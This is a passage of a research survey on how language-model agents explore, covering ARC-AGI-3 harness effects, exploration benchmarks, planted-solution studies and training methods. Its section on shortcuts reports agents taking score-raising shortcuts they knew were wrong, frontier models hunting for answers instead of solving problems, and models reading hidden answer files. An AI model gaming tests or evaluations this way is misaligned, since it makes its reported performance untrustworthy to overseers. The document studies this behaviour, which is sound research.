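ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September, reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. According to Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, this figure covers completed levels in the adapter at the highest reasoning setting, where Astra took on average 51.7% fewer moves per level. The 96% therefore does not apply to the standard score of 62.7%.

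Astra did this partly by describing each game in its own compact notation. In one game with a rotating hub, it recorded the current level, the hub's orientation and the length of each mechanism in a line of abbreviations, and noted which control did what. Marcus, who has long advocated such symbolic models, welcomes the result in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), but points out that nobody yet knows how robust the ability is.

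### How much of the failure was lost memory?

OpenAI attributed the low scores in July to the harness removing information from the model's context. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could still read its past moves and the short notes that went with them, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. When the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part, including the early moves where a player learns what the controls do.

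OpenAI reran the 25 public games with two settings changed. One kept the reasoning from earlier moves in the context. The other, called compaction, replaced old material with a summary. Sol wrote about a sixth as much text, and its score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. It finished all six levels of one game in which no model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

OpenAI doesn't report a score for either setting alone, so this test can't show which helped more. The company also sells the interface it recommends. But the Foundation's own runs with Astra show a large effect too, and they use games that developers can't see.

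| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

With the standard harness, Astra's score depends heavily on how much it thinks before each move, but with the adapter it hardly depends on this at all. This makes sense if much of the extra thinking in the standard harness goes into working out again what the model had understood a moment earlier. The adapter runs also cost less, at about $17,000 to $19,000, compared with $26,000 to $48,000 for the standard harness.

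TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that, in the same data, Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to "none". At that setting there should be little or no private reasoning to preserve. Either the model did its thinking in its ordinary replies, or most of the benefit came from the adapter's better record of the game. OpenAI describes the two settings as a pair, which leaves this unclear, but testing each one separately would easily settle it.

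One way to estimate the role of memory is to measure how much of a model's shortfall from 100% disappears when the harness stops discarding things. The adapter removed 96% of the shortfall for Astra at maximum effort and 95% for Gemini 4 Argon. So for the best models from September onwards, lost memory accounted for nearly all of what looked like a failure to explore or plan. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the best OpenAI model of July, restoring memory with the two settings removed 29% of the shortfall on the easier public games.

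These percentages are rough because the score squares any inefficiency. A model that finished every level with 26% more actions than the baseline would score about 63%, the same as Astra in the standard harness. A player that forgets a few results and has to repeat those tests could score that low and still solve every game.

Hardly any evidence compares the March models with and without a harness. The Foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested those harnesses on the other games. In a variant of one game, a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1%. In another game, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% both with and without the harness. Even an early model could play some of these games very well with the right help, but the help didn't carry over reliably to other games.

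Lost memory and poor exploration aren't fully separate either. The standard harness lets a model write down whatever it likes, so failing to record that it has already tested the blue button is the model's own mistake. Fable 5.2 did better than GPT-6.2 Astra in the standard harness but worse in the adapter. Its lead in the standard harness may be largely due to better note-taking.

In the fog maze, by contrast, keeping the model's earlier thoughts in the context didn't help. The record of moves and views already contained everything the agent needed. In a game with unstated rules, the most useful thing the agent gets from past moves is a conclusion, such as "the red tile resets the level", which a raw list of frames doesn't contain in words. Summaries of past results also helped the stronger models in bandits, but a simple program could write those summaries.

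### Writing the rules down as a program

Other harnesses have the model state its conclusions as code. Schema, one of the best-known, has the model write a program of each game and test it. The general method works as follows:

1. The agent makes a few moves and saves every frame.
2. It writes a program that takes a frame and an action and predicts the next frame.
3. The harness runs the program on all the saved moves. Any wrong prediction shows that the supposed rules are wrong or incomplete.
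4. The agent corrects the program until it reproduces the whole record.
5. It searches inside the program for a series of actions that would win, then plays them in the real game. If a frame differs from the prediction, it stops and returns to step 4.

Writing the rules as a program makes a vague belief about them testable. It also suits the scoring, which counts only real moves, because the agent can try thousands of moves inside its program. If the agent keeps two programs that both fit the record, it can look for an action for which they predict different results, the kind of test it would choose to maximize expected information gain. The model still has to think of the rules, however, and a program that fits every saved frame can be wrong about a situation that hasn't come up yet, so the agent still has to create new situations.

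Simpler designs can work about as well. The best open-source entry at the competition's first milestone, in June 2026, was "The Duck" from the team Tufa Labs. ARC Prize says it has a small open model treat each game as an interactive coding problem and play by writing and running Python. Strands Agents, which makes a toolkit for building agents, gave Claude Opus 5 a searchable log of everything that had happened in the game. They cite research in which this approach used 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer billed tokens than Schema and a similar harness called WorldModeler, with comparable scores. Faisal reports that Fox and colleagues won the competition's best-paper prize with a design in which the model uses code to search a complete history.

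A log on disk can't decay the way the models' maps of rooms did. But it only stores what happened, and the agent has to know what to look up.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent with more explicit bookkeeping. It runs on the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, using a single graphics card and no internet access. The agent tests its ideas about the rules with short batches of actions. It records confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts in files that survive when its context fills up. It has no separately trained method for exploring, although one of the submissions switched to weights trained by reinforcement learning after six hours. The agent scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. Tufa Labs won the final competition with 72.56%.

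These scores come from different games than the official ones, so the two aren't directly comparable. Still, small open models have scored below 10% on the official leaderboard, and these entries are above 70%. The Foundation would attribute much of the difference to the people who designed the agents. A harness can include good advice about the benchmark, such as testing one key at a time or keeping a list of rejected rules, and an agent that follows this advice hasn't shown that it would have thought of it. That may not matter to someone who only wants an agent that explores well, but the standard harness gives a more informative score of what the model can do on its own.

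### A visible board and an undo button

ARC-AGI-3 mostly tests whether an agent can work out hidden rules and goals. Some of the state can also be out of sight, such as the effect of an earlier move, but the player usually sees the whole board at every turn, so it rarely has to search for a place or remember what is behind a wall. An agent could therefore score 100% without being able to search a partly hidden space thoroughly.

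The games are also deterministic, so the player never has to decide whether a surprising result was due to chance, unlike in the tiger problem. In games with an undo action, the player can reverse a bad experiment for a small penalty. Each game has a definite end, and the Foundation itself says that the benchmark doesn't represent the complexity or open-endedness of the real world.

It is also unclear how unfamiliar the games still are to the models. Their format has been public since March, and the Foundation warned at the launch that a developer could train a model on large numbers of invented games of the same type. That would raise scores on the hidden games too, without making the model much better at working out anything else. No public evidence shows whether this contributed to the jump between July and September. The same models' results on other tasks, such as Astra's in the Minecraft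 buildings, suggest that the improvement isn't confined to these games, but the rules of those tasks aren't hidden.

The biggest limitation for studying exploration is that the score counts all actions alike. A player that took 40 actions on a level may have used 30 for experiments and 10 for the solution, or 5 for experiments and 35 for a clumsy solution. When Astra finishes in half as many moves as a typical person, it may have needed fewer experiments, or it may have planned a shorter route once it knew the rules. The Foundation's maps of reachable states could help distinguish these explanations. For any level small enough to map completely, they give the length of the shortest solution for a player who already knows the rules. Any extra actions were experiments or mistakes.

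## Do agents with a job to do look around, and use what they find?

In ARC-AGI-3, most of the task is working out the surroundings, but an agent that tidies a kitchen or repairs a program has to explore only as far as the job requires. A success rate doesn't show whether an agent that failed never found the information it needed, or found it but didn't change what it was doing.

### A hundred free steps

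*Look Before You Leap* measures exploration separately from task performance. The agent is given no task, only a prompt to explore a text world systematically in up to 100 steps. The worlds are ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and TextCraft, a game in which the agent gathers materials and discovers recipes. Software reads each game's internal state and lists checkpoints: places to visit, objects to handle, and actions that work, such as opening a particular drawer. Coverage is the share of these checkpoints that the agent reaches.

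In the full procedure, called "explore-then-act", the agent explores and then writes a summary of what it has learned, which the harness adds to the prompt for the real task. Qwen3-4B always does the real task, whichever model explored. The last column shows how much the summary changed Qwen3-4B's success rate, averaged over the three worlds.

| Explorer | Average coverage | Steps in ScienceWorld | Coverage in ScienceWorld | Change in later success (points) |
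|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2% | 63 | 32.1% | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on tasks | 12.6% | 7 | 15.4% | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | 88 | 29.3% | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on tasks | 18.8% | 43 | 12.9% | −0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.9% | 98 | 33.7% | −1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | 51 | 38.7% | +2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | 98 | 89.3% | +8.6 |

Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, is the newest model here and explored far more thoroughly than the rest. Its notes raised Qwen3-4B's success rate in ScienceWorld from 5% to 17%. Some of the other models stopped early, but that explains only part of the gap, since Llama took as many steps in ScienceWorld as Claude and covered little more than a third as much. The study has no random explorer for comparison, so we can't tell whether 30% coverage is better or worse than chance.

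Training on tasks made both Qwen models explore less. An agent that earns rewards only for finished jobs has no reason to open a drawer that the job doesn't involve. In one household, a task-trained model ended its exploration at the first step. It then summarized how such games usually work and wrote in the summary that it still needed to explore.

### When exploring first does harm

All five open explorers slightly lowered the later agent's performance in all three worlds. The largest loss was 3.4 points, for Qwen3-4B in TextCraft. The researchers attribute the losses to shallow or repetitive exploration, which fills the prompt with incomplete and distracting notes. In a separate ALFWorld test, even an agent trained to explore lowered later success when it had only ten steps.

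The individual losses are small enough to be chance. ALFWorld has 274 test tasks, and at a success rate near 31%, chance gives a standard deviation of almost 3 points. All fifteen comparisons show losses, but they aren't independent. Most of those within each world share a baseline, so one lucky baseline run would make every comparison that uses it look worse. The figures for Qwen2.5-7B are also identical to those in another experiment where that model did the tasks itself, so that row may not follow the stated design. The safer conclusion is that poor exploration didn't help, although it used extra steps.

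### Rewarding coverage

The same researchers then trained small models to explore. In most training runs, the model received a reward for completing a task. In one run out of six, it had no task and its reward was its coverage. These are the average success rates for Qwen3-4B, which now did both the exploring and the task:

| Training | Straight to the task | After exploring |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4% | 21.2% |
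| Task rewards only | 73.9% | 73.5% |
| Coverage rewards only | 48.7% | 52.1% |
| Both | 77.2% | 79.5% |

Only the models trained with coverage rewards benefited from exploring first. But more than half of the improvement from 73.9% to 79.5% appeared without a separate exploration phase. This seems to be because the training taught the agent to try something else when an action fails, which is useful at any stage of a job. In failed runs, the agent trained with task rewards only never recovered from an error, and 63% of its actions were repeats. With both rewards, the share of repeats fell to 25% and the recovery rate rose to 20%.

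The method needs a list of everything worth discovering, which a game engine can supply but nobody has for an unfamiliar company's software. The researchers also point out that many real environments are too large to explore in advance, so an agent has to decide what to look at while it works.

### A quiz after the job

In *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested what agents learn about a place while working in it. Their method, Task2Quiz, uses 30 text-game buildings with 3 to 20 rooms. The agent first does a set of jobs, such as fetching a key from the canteen floor. The researchers chose jobs whose solutions together pass through every reachable room and involve every object. The agent then answers questions about where things are, how rooms connect, which key fits which lock, and whether a box was locked.

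Software checks the record to see whether the agent had the chance to learn each answer. If the agent never entered the kitchen, the correct answer to a question about the apple there is "non-answerable". The table shows agents without added memory software.

| Model | Jobs completed | All questions | Locations | Hidden properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 69% | 50% | 63% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64% | 54% | 68% | 28% |
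| GLM-4.6 | 61% | 52% | 63% | 36% |
| Qwen3-32B | 34% | 59% | 63% | 44% |

Liu and colleagues attribute the models' errors more to a lack of exploration than to a failure to recall. The models, all from 2025, did best on locations, which an agent can often read off a single observation. They did worst on properties such as whether a box is locked, which an agent learns only by trying to open it. Three add-on memory systems did not consistently improve quiz scores, and all three lowered the number of jobs completed.

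This argument is weaker than it looks, because the scoring removes most of the penalty for not exploring. An agent that stayed in its first room and answered "non-answerable" to nearly everything would have an almost perfect score. This probably helps explain why Qwen3-32B had the best quiz result despite completing the fewest jobs. The researchers' breakdown shows that models often got questions about directions and connections right by declining to answer. They did poorly on hidden properties, both at recalling or understanding answers they had seen and at noticing when they hadn't seen the answer.

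Questions about properties have a further complication. They ask about the start of the game, but the agent changes some properties as it works, by unlocking boxes and opening doors. A more direct measure of exploration would be the share of questions that each agent had the chance to answer, which the software already calculates.

It is also debatable whether these agents should have explored more. Their instructions described a job but didn't mention a quiz. Leaving an irrelevant box shut is efficient, and is a weakness only if a later job depends on the contents.

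### Answers in plain sight

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) removed almost all the difficulty of finding useful information. In three sets of practical tasks, they put a complete solution to each task where the agent was likely to see it. In Terminal-Bench (command-line jobs) and SWE-Bench Verified (bugs in real programs), the solution was in a file called solution.sh in the working folder. In AppWorld, where agents handle everyday chores through simulated apps, the agent could get it through an extra command, described in the help text as one that "returns the complete solution to this task".

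The models, all from 2025, were OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.7 from China, and versions of Cohere's Command A Reasoning that the researchers had trained further. Each agent attempted each task ten times. In the table, "seen" means the solution's name or description appeared in the agent's context, and "used" means the agent issued a command mentioning the solution, for instance to read the file. Both are shares of all runs.

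| Model | Terminal-Bench, seen / used | SWE-Bench, seen / used | AppWorld, seen / used |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 81% / 37% | 98% / 17% | 98% / 0.5% |
| GLM-4.7 | 79% / 50% | 53% / 6% | 100% / 0.3% |
| Command A, trained on terminal tasks | 80% / 50% | 94% / 15% | 91% / 6% |

The paper's summary that agents ignore discovered solutions in most trials is too strong for Terminal-Bench. In runs where the agent saw the solution file, GLM-4.7 and Command A used it about 63% of the time, and gpt-oss-120b used it 46% of the time. The summary clearly holds on the other two benchmarks.

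The prompts differed too. On Terminal-Bench, the agent was told to investigate every file it found before starting the task, so even 63% means it often didn't follow the instruction. gpt-oss-120b used the file in 37% of runs with an instruction to explore and 23% without one. The AppWorld prompt only told agents to read the help text and find out which commands were available.

Ignoring the file lowered gpt-oss-120b's completion rate on Terminal-Bench. It completed 44.5% of tasks without a planted solution, 55.9% with one, and 81.7% when the prompt also told it to run the file. The difference of about 26 points between the last two figures is similar to the exploitation gap in the Treasure Rooms, because the agent had seen where the answer was but didn't benefit from it.

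### Overlooked or declined?

An agent might leave a solution file alone because it doesn't realise the file matters, or because it sees using the file as cheating. Avoiding the file for the second reason would often be good behaviour. NIST, the US standards agency, considers it cheating when an agent solves a test with information the test wasn't meant to provide.

Engländer and colleagues favour the first explanation. They used GLM-4.7 to classify the cases where the agent didn't use the solution, based on the agent's written reasoning over the three turns after each sighting. GLM-4.7 classified none of these cases as suspicion of a trap, and at most 5% as a stated preference for the agent's own approach. On SWE-Bench, the reasoning didn't mention the solution in over 96% of these cases. On Terminal-Bench, however, gpt-oss-120b mentioned it in about half of them, usually without any plan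 to look inside.

The judge's five categories did not include "this would be cheating". The judge would probably have classified a model with that worry as preferring its own approach, so the worry can't have been common in the written reasoning. But a model could also have learned in training to avoid answer files without writing down a reason, and this method would not detect that.

Other results in the paper also bear on the question:

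- More reasoning led to more use. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used a solution it had seen 18% of the time at low effort and 46% at high effort. The researchers argue that deliberate avoidance wouldn't fade with more thought.
- A message at the moment of discovery, asking whether anything the agent had observed could be relevant, raised use from 37% to 53% of runs.
- Agents on SWE-Bench used the solution less when they also had a file-editing tool. It is hard to see why an editor would give a model more scruples, but it could easily make the model go straight to editing.
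- Calling the file README.md on Terminal-Bench made no difference (37.5%), although nothing about that name suggests cheating.

Together these results make oversight the better explanation for the two file-based benchmarks. They don't settle the matter, because the message about relevance could also have worked as permission. When told to use the file, gpt-oss-120b did so in 95% of runs, which shows that it was able to but doesn't explain why it usually didn't without being told.

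AppWorld has the most striking numbers but the least evidence about what causes them. The researchers didn't try the relevance message or different names there, and more reasoning left gpt-oss-120b's use of what it found near zero. In one printed example, the agent lists the apps, and "solution" appears between a note-taking app and one for splitting bills. The agent then opens the phone app, which its task calls for. It looks as if it was scanning the list for an app it already had in mind.

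### What other models do with a shortcut

Most other tests don't show language models generally declining anything that looks like cheating. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, data-analysis tasks with an optional shortcut that raised the visible score but failed on new data. The agents took the shortcut in 57% of runs. For six of the seven, the records of those runs nearly always showed that the agent knew something was wrong. A rule against such shortcuts reduced the rate by only 6 percentage points on average, though by 24 for GPT-5.4. More recently, *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) found that on hard programming problems, nearly every frontier model tested went looking for the answer instead of working it out.

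These agents were trying to raise a score or were stuck on a hard problem, so they had more reason to take a shortcut than an agent doing a routine chore. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) is closer to Engländer's set-up. It tested twelve models on text games with answer files hidden in a small attached file system. Models read the answer in between 0% (GPT-5.4) and 56% (Grok 4.1 Fast) of three-game runs. The rate for gpt-oss-120b was 11%, so it does not always avoid reading answers. The low rates are ambiguous because a model that never found the file also counts as not reading it.

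Roth and colleagues also varied the prompt for five models. The models used hidden answers and planted bugs less often when the prompt told them to follow the rules, and even less often when it forbade cheating. Models can therefore decline a shortcut because of a rule. The study did not include a prompt that openly allowed the shortcut.

Adding that prompt to Engländer's tasks would separate the two explanations. One group of agents would read that they may use anything they find, including existing solutions, and the other group's prompt would not mention this. The prompt must not name the file, because that would also point the agent to it. Half of each group would find an answer key, and the other half would find a legitimate aid with the same content, such as a colleague's script for the same job. If agents had been declining to cheat, permission should greatly increase their use of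 the answer key, and they should use the colleague's script even without permission. If they had been overlooking the answer key, neither permission nor the type of file should matter much, but a neutral reminder to reconsider what they have seen should help in all four groups. Asking each agent afterwards whether it saw anything useful would provide a further check.

### Using legitimate information

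Agents also fail to use information when using it clearly wouldn't be cheating. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tracked four models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, as they searched the web. When they found evidence for the right answer, it appeared in their reasoning or final answer within three rounds 25% to 32% of the time. They mostly searched for support for their own guesses instead of following up on what they had found. In *ContextBench* (2026), coding agents built on models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 often opened the relevant code but didn't keep or use it for the final repair. Reluctance to cheat can't explain either result, which makes it more plausible that agents overlooked the planted solutions too.

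Agents do use information from a source they expect to be useful. Many software projects include a file of instructions for coding agents. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) found that agents used one Python tool 1.6 times per task when this file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. The difference from solution.sh may be that agents already treat such a file as guidance.

Sometimes the main difficulty is finding information or writing code, rather than using what was found. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026), five of six web-search agents made most of their errors because they hadn't found the necessary evidence. In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026), two frontier agents had the knowledge they needed but couldn't write the code, so giving them more background on a project made no measurable difference to how many of 17 tasks they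 solved.

An agent can also fail to react when evidence is missing. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) removed one decisive record from cases where agents had to check the facts before acting. The agents acted 37 to 45 percentage points less often, but still went ahead in about half of the runs. In 65 of the 66 runs where they acted, they called the tool that would have returned the missing record, though not necessarily before acting.

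## Can better exploration be programmed or trained?

If a fix improves a model's exploration, that is evidence of what the model was missing. Gemma 2 nearly matched UCB once software had tried every arm for it, and GPT-4o listened for longer in the tiger problem once separate code computed its belief. Researchers have also tried more general fixes. They have had language models carry out the steps of a known exploration algorithm, trained new networks from scratch to learn in context, and trained existing language models on tasks that require exploration.

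### Posterior sampling with three language models

Arumugam and Griffiths split posterior sampling into three jobs and gave each to a separately prompted language model:

1. One model reads the current belief, written in ordinary language, and produces a single specific hypothesis that fits it.
2. Another chooses every action in the episode as if that hypothesis were true.
3. After the episode, a third reads the record and rewrites the belief.

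None of the prompts includes an instruction to explore, so the agent explores only because the sampled hypotheses vary. The rival designs also use language models but rely on the models themselves to explore. One puts past episodes in the prompt. Another, Reflexion, has the model write advice to itself after each episode. A third has models simulate the outcome of each action and choose the best action.

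In two puzzles without noise, posterior sampling had the lowest regret of these agents. One was a lock with 720 possible codes, each made of three different digits, and the agent had eight attempts to open it. The other was a version of the word game Wordle. In both, the agent learns after each digit or letter whether it is correct, belongs elsewhere or doesn't occur. Reflexion's early advice was mostly to try untested digits, without specifying how. The simulating agent never saw a reward, so it couldn't distinguish good actions from bad and chose at random.

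Replacing GPT-4o with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 improved every design in Wordle. But even with R1, the best competing design did not significantly beat posterior sampling run with GPT-4o, so on this task a fixed procedure made up for a weaker model.

Posterior sampling can only choose among hypotheses that someone has thought of, as a customer-service task shows. The agent has 20 turns to find out what is wrong with a customer's device or account by asking questions and suggesting fixes. GPT-4o first wrote a list of possible faults with probabilities, but the true fault was sometimes missing. With this list, posterior sampling did about as well as the competing methods. It did far better when the researchers made sure the list included the true fault, though the comparison isn't quite fair because the competing methods had no such list.

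### When drawing and planning go wrong

The random draw was the weak point on the five-armed bandit that Krishnamurthy and colleagues used. The prompt told GPT-4o to sample from its belief about each arm rather than just report the average. At a temperature of 1 or below, it still often produced a hypothesis in which the arm with the most successes was best, so the agent played almost greedily. At 1.2, the agent had lower regret over 100 rounds than classical Thompson sampling, but this was the best of four settings on the same bandit, with only 20 runs each. In a bandit, a few lines of code can make the draw correctly, so there is little reason to use a language model for it.

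Planning was the harder problem. Arumugam and Griffiths tested it on a shortened, three-state version of the RiverSwim task, in which swimming upstream succeeds only 35% of the time. Each episode lasts six moves, so an agent that stays downstream earns at most 0.03 (0.005 per move), while the upstream end offers a reward of 1. Even an agent that always swims upstream reaches that end in at most about two thirds of episodes, so a failed attempt doesn't show that the plan was wrong.

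With GPT-4o in all three roles, regret grew at an almost steady rate, so the agent was hardly learning. With o1-mini, an early reasoning model, regret levelled off and was comparable to that of classical posterior sampling. The competing agents still did poorly with o1-mini. Reflexion stopped trying to go upstream after failed attempts and took the small reward instead. The agent with past episodes in its prompt found the best policy in just over a quarter of runs with GPT-4o and did slightly worse with o1-mini.

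This success didn't carry over to a slightly larger problem. With one more state and episodes lengthened to 20 moves, o1-mini's regret grew steadily again. The model that maintained the belief still counted visits correctly, but the sampled hypotheses often included passages and rewards that didn't exist, and the acting model often chose badly even when its hypothesis was accurate. GPT-4o had failed in a similar way on the shorter river. Even when told where every downstream move led, it sometimes misread the probabilities or didn't plan far enough ahead. So in this task, an exploration rule also needed a model that could plan when actions have uncertain results.

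Posterior sampling never acts only to gain information, and this known weakness also showed up in Wordle. Once the agent knows three of the five letters, every guess it considers possible repeats them, so it tests only two new letters at a time. A guess made of new letters could not be the answer but might reveal more.

Arumugam and Griffiths therefore had language models estimate each action's expected loss and information gain, then used code to find the best compromise between the two. They tested this on a bandit with ten ordinary arms, one of which gives a reward of 1 while the rest give nothing. An eleventh arm gives a reward of 1 ÷ (2 × the number of the winning arm), so a reward of 0.125 identifies arm 4. In all ten runs, the new agent pulled the informative arm first and the winning arm from then on. The posterior-sampling agent had no reason to pull the informative arm, which can't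 be the best one. The new method also did better on the combination lock, but its estimates covered only one step ahead.

### Transformers trained from scratch

Before testing general-purpose language models in this way, researchers trained transformers, the type of network behind these models, specifically for in-context reinforcement learning. These networks read sequences of states, actions and rewards instead of ordinary text.

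Algorithm Distillation, which Laskin and colleagues introduced in 2022, runs an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on many tasks and saves each complete learning history, from the first poor attempts to the last good ones. A transformer then learns to predict the next action in these histories. To predict well, it has to reproduce the improvement as well as the final behaviour. It can then improve on a new task without any change to its weights. The transformer copies the original algorithm's way of exploring, including its weaknesses.

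The decision-pretrained transformer (DPT), from Lee and colleagues in 2023, copies correct answers instead. In training, it sees some data from a task and has to name the best action in a given state, which the researchers already know. The link to posterior sampling follows from how the network learns. The usual training loss is lowest, on average, when the network's probability for each action equals the probability that the action is best, given the data:

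p(a | data) = Pr(a is the best action | data)

Suppose the data leave an 80% chance that the left arm of a bandit is better. A perfectly trained network then chooses left 80% of the time. Thompson sampling does the same, because the left arm is better in 80% of its draws, but nobody programmed the network to calculate these probabilities.

In environments with states, the network must also act consistently from one move to the next. If it draws afresh at every move, it will keep switching direction, like the explorer in the corridor. To prevent this, it has to treat its own earlier moves in the episode as correct, so that a first step to the left makes further steps to the left more likely. The equivalence also assumes perfect training and a new task from the same distribution as the training tasks.

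Norman and Clune's First-Explore (2023) trains one policy to gather information and another to use it. Training rewards the explorer when its episode helps the exploiter do better afterwards. The explorer can therefore take a useful detour even if it lowers its score, like the one in the Treasure Rooms example that lost 6 points but revealed a better route.

More recent results under partial observability are less encouraging for DPT. Zhang, Aghaei and Saghafian (2026), in *Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making*, compared it with a fine-tuned Llama 2 model on a small energy-management problem. At each step, the agent either charges a device with ten energy levels or uses it to earn a reward, which is larger at higher levels. The agent sees a reading of the energy level that may be wrong. The table shows the share of the best policy's reward that each model failed to earn after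 training on 3,200 versions of the problem.

| Chance that the reading is correct | DPT | Fine-tuned Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 22% | 16% |
| 80% | 25% | 10% |
| 100% | 26% | 9% |

DPT did no better with perfect readings than with poor ones. In a fully observed version with 15 steps, it missed 43% of the reward, almost as much as random choice (46%). Partial observability therefore doesn't seem to have been its main difficulty. It may have had too few examples to learn from scratch.

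### Copying good decisions in a POMDP

Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 2 by supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts a model to reproduce example outputs. For each training problem, they calculated the best policy or a close approximation, wrote out its moves as text, and trained the model to continue such records. In the 15-step version, fine-tuning reduced the shortfall from 43% to 15%. The model also performed well when readings were slightly more or less reliable than in training, missing about 10% of the reward.

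This is good evidence that a language model can learn to act well on noisy readings, but only weak evidence that it can learn to explore. At test time, the prompt already contains two demonstrations by the best policy for that exact problem. The agent also has no separate action for gathering information, like listening for the tiger, because it gets a new reading whatever it does.

The problem is clearest in another of their tests, Darkroom, where the agent earns a point each time it chooses to stay on a goal cell hidden in a 100-cell grid. On goals it hadn't trained on, the fine-tuned model averaged about 87 points in 100 steps, compared with 92 for a player who knows the location. But the demonstrations in its prompt lead to the same goal, and the model was following them rather than exploring. Without them, even a perfect sweep would average only about 25 points if the goal could be anywhere,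 because testing each new cell would take two steps.

In the five-step version of the energy problem, replacing the demonstrations with random play raised the shortfall from about 3% to about 20%. An agent that explores on its own has to produce a useful record itself, which this training doesn't teach it to do.

### Training on many kinds of tasks

Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, tried to teach exploration in general. Their method, Paprika, uses ten kinds of text tasks in which the player has to gather information, including Twenty Questions, Wordle, Battleship, Minesweeper, murder mysteries and a bandit. The researchers used Llama 3.1 8B:

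1. The model plays each training task many times, usually 20, at a high temperature so that its attempts differ.
2. Software pairs the best attempt, the one that succeeded in the fewest turns, with a worse one.
3. Training first teaches the model to imitate successful attempts, then to prefer the better attempt in each pair.

Training a model on attempts at a task doesn't require a known algorithm for it to copy, which is an advantage in a murder mystery. After training on about 22,500 attempts, the model's average success rate rose by 47% of its original value, and it needed fewer turns. Its scores on general tests of knowledge and mathematics hardly changed.

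To test transfer, Tajwar and colleagues trained a model on nine kinds of task and tested it on a tenth. When the tenth was the bandit task, training raised the model's success rate on it from 42.25% to 62.25%. Performance also improved on the other left-out tasks they report, though hardly at all on Mastermind, a code-breaking game.

Training on other games improved the model's play on the bandit, but the trained model still did worse than a very simple schedule would. In the bandit task, the player pulls arms 20 times and then names the best one. The best arm pays with a probability between 0.6 and 0.7, and each of the others with a probability of at most 0.4. With five arms, as in the paper's sample prompt, a player that pulled each arm four times and named the one with the best average would be right about three quarters of the time.

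### Rewarding an attempt for what comes after it

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a failed attempt no credit for revealing something useful. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, changed this with a method called LaMer. The agent gets up to three attempts at the same task and writes a short reflection after each failure. The credit for an attempt includes the returns of later attempts, multiplied by a discount γ for each attempt in between:

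credit = return now + γ × next return + γ² × the return after that

With a discount factor of γ = 0.6 and a reward of 1 for success, a failed first attempt gets credit of 0.6 if the second attempt succeeds and 0.36 if only the third does. Training therefore rewards failed attempts that help later ones succeed. It also rewards useful reflections, judged by the result of the next attempt.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B this way on Minesweeper, WebShop (a simulated online shop) and Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle). The table shows the share of tasks the model solved within one, two or three attempts, alongside the results from the strongest ordinary training method.

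| Task | Ordinary training | LaMer |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 42% / 44% / 44% | 42% / 52% / 56% |
| Minesweeper | 52% / 55% / 55% | 44% / 66% / 74% |
| WebShop | 73% / 75% / 75% | 68% / 84% / 89% |

Two extra attempts added only 2 or 3 percentage points to the ordinarily trained agent's score, but 14 to 30 points to LaMer's. On Minesweeper and WebShop, LaMer's first attempt was worse than the ordinarily trained agent's. We would expect this from an agent that gives up some immediate reward to learn more, and it means the method is a bad choice when only one attempt counts.

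Some of the gain must come from learning to use failures to plan better rather than from exploring hidden states, because LaMer leads by 12 points in Sokoban, where the whole board is visible. The memory experiments suggest the same. With only the reflections in the context, the agent solved 56% of the Sokoban tasks within three attempts, compared with 35% with only the raw record. It also did better on Minesweeper and WebShop with reflections alone than with both.

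LaMer kept its advantage on harder versions of the same games, leading by about 10 points on Sokoban and 5 on Minesweeper at the highest difficulty. In ALFWorld, Jiang and colleagues trained agents on four kinds of household chores and tested them on two others. On chores that involve cooling an object, the success rate was 43% without training, 58% with ordinary reinforcement learning and 81% with LaMer. On chores with two objects, the figures were 21%, 36% and 50%. However, the households were of a familiar kind, and cooling an object is a lot like heating one, which was one of the training chores.

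### Learning from notes, then doing without them

An agent can't learn from success if it never succeeds during training. *Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from ScienceWorld in which the agent has to turn on a red light bulb that isn't in the room. The agent tries to focus on the missing bulb, fails, and keeps making the same mistake as training continues. The training method, GRPO, compares each attempt with the average of a group of attempts. If every attempt fails in the same way, none is better than average and the model has nothing to learn from.

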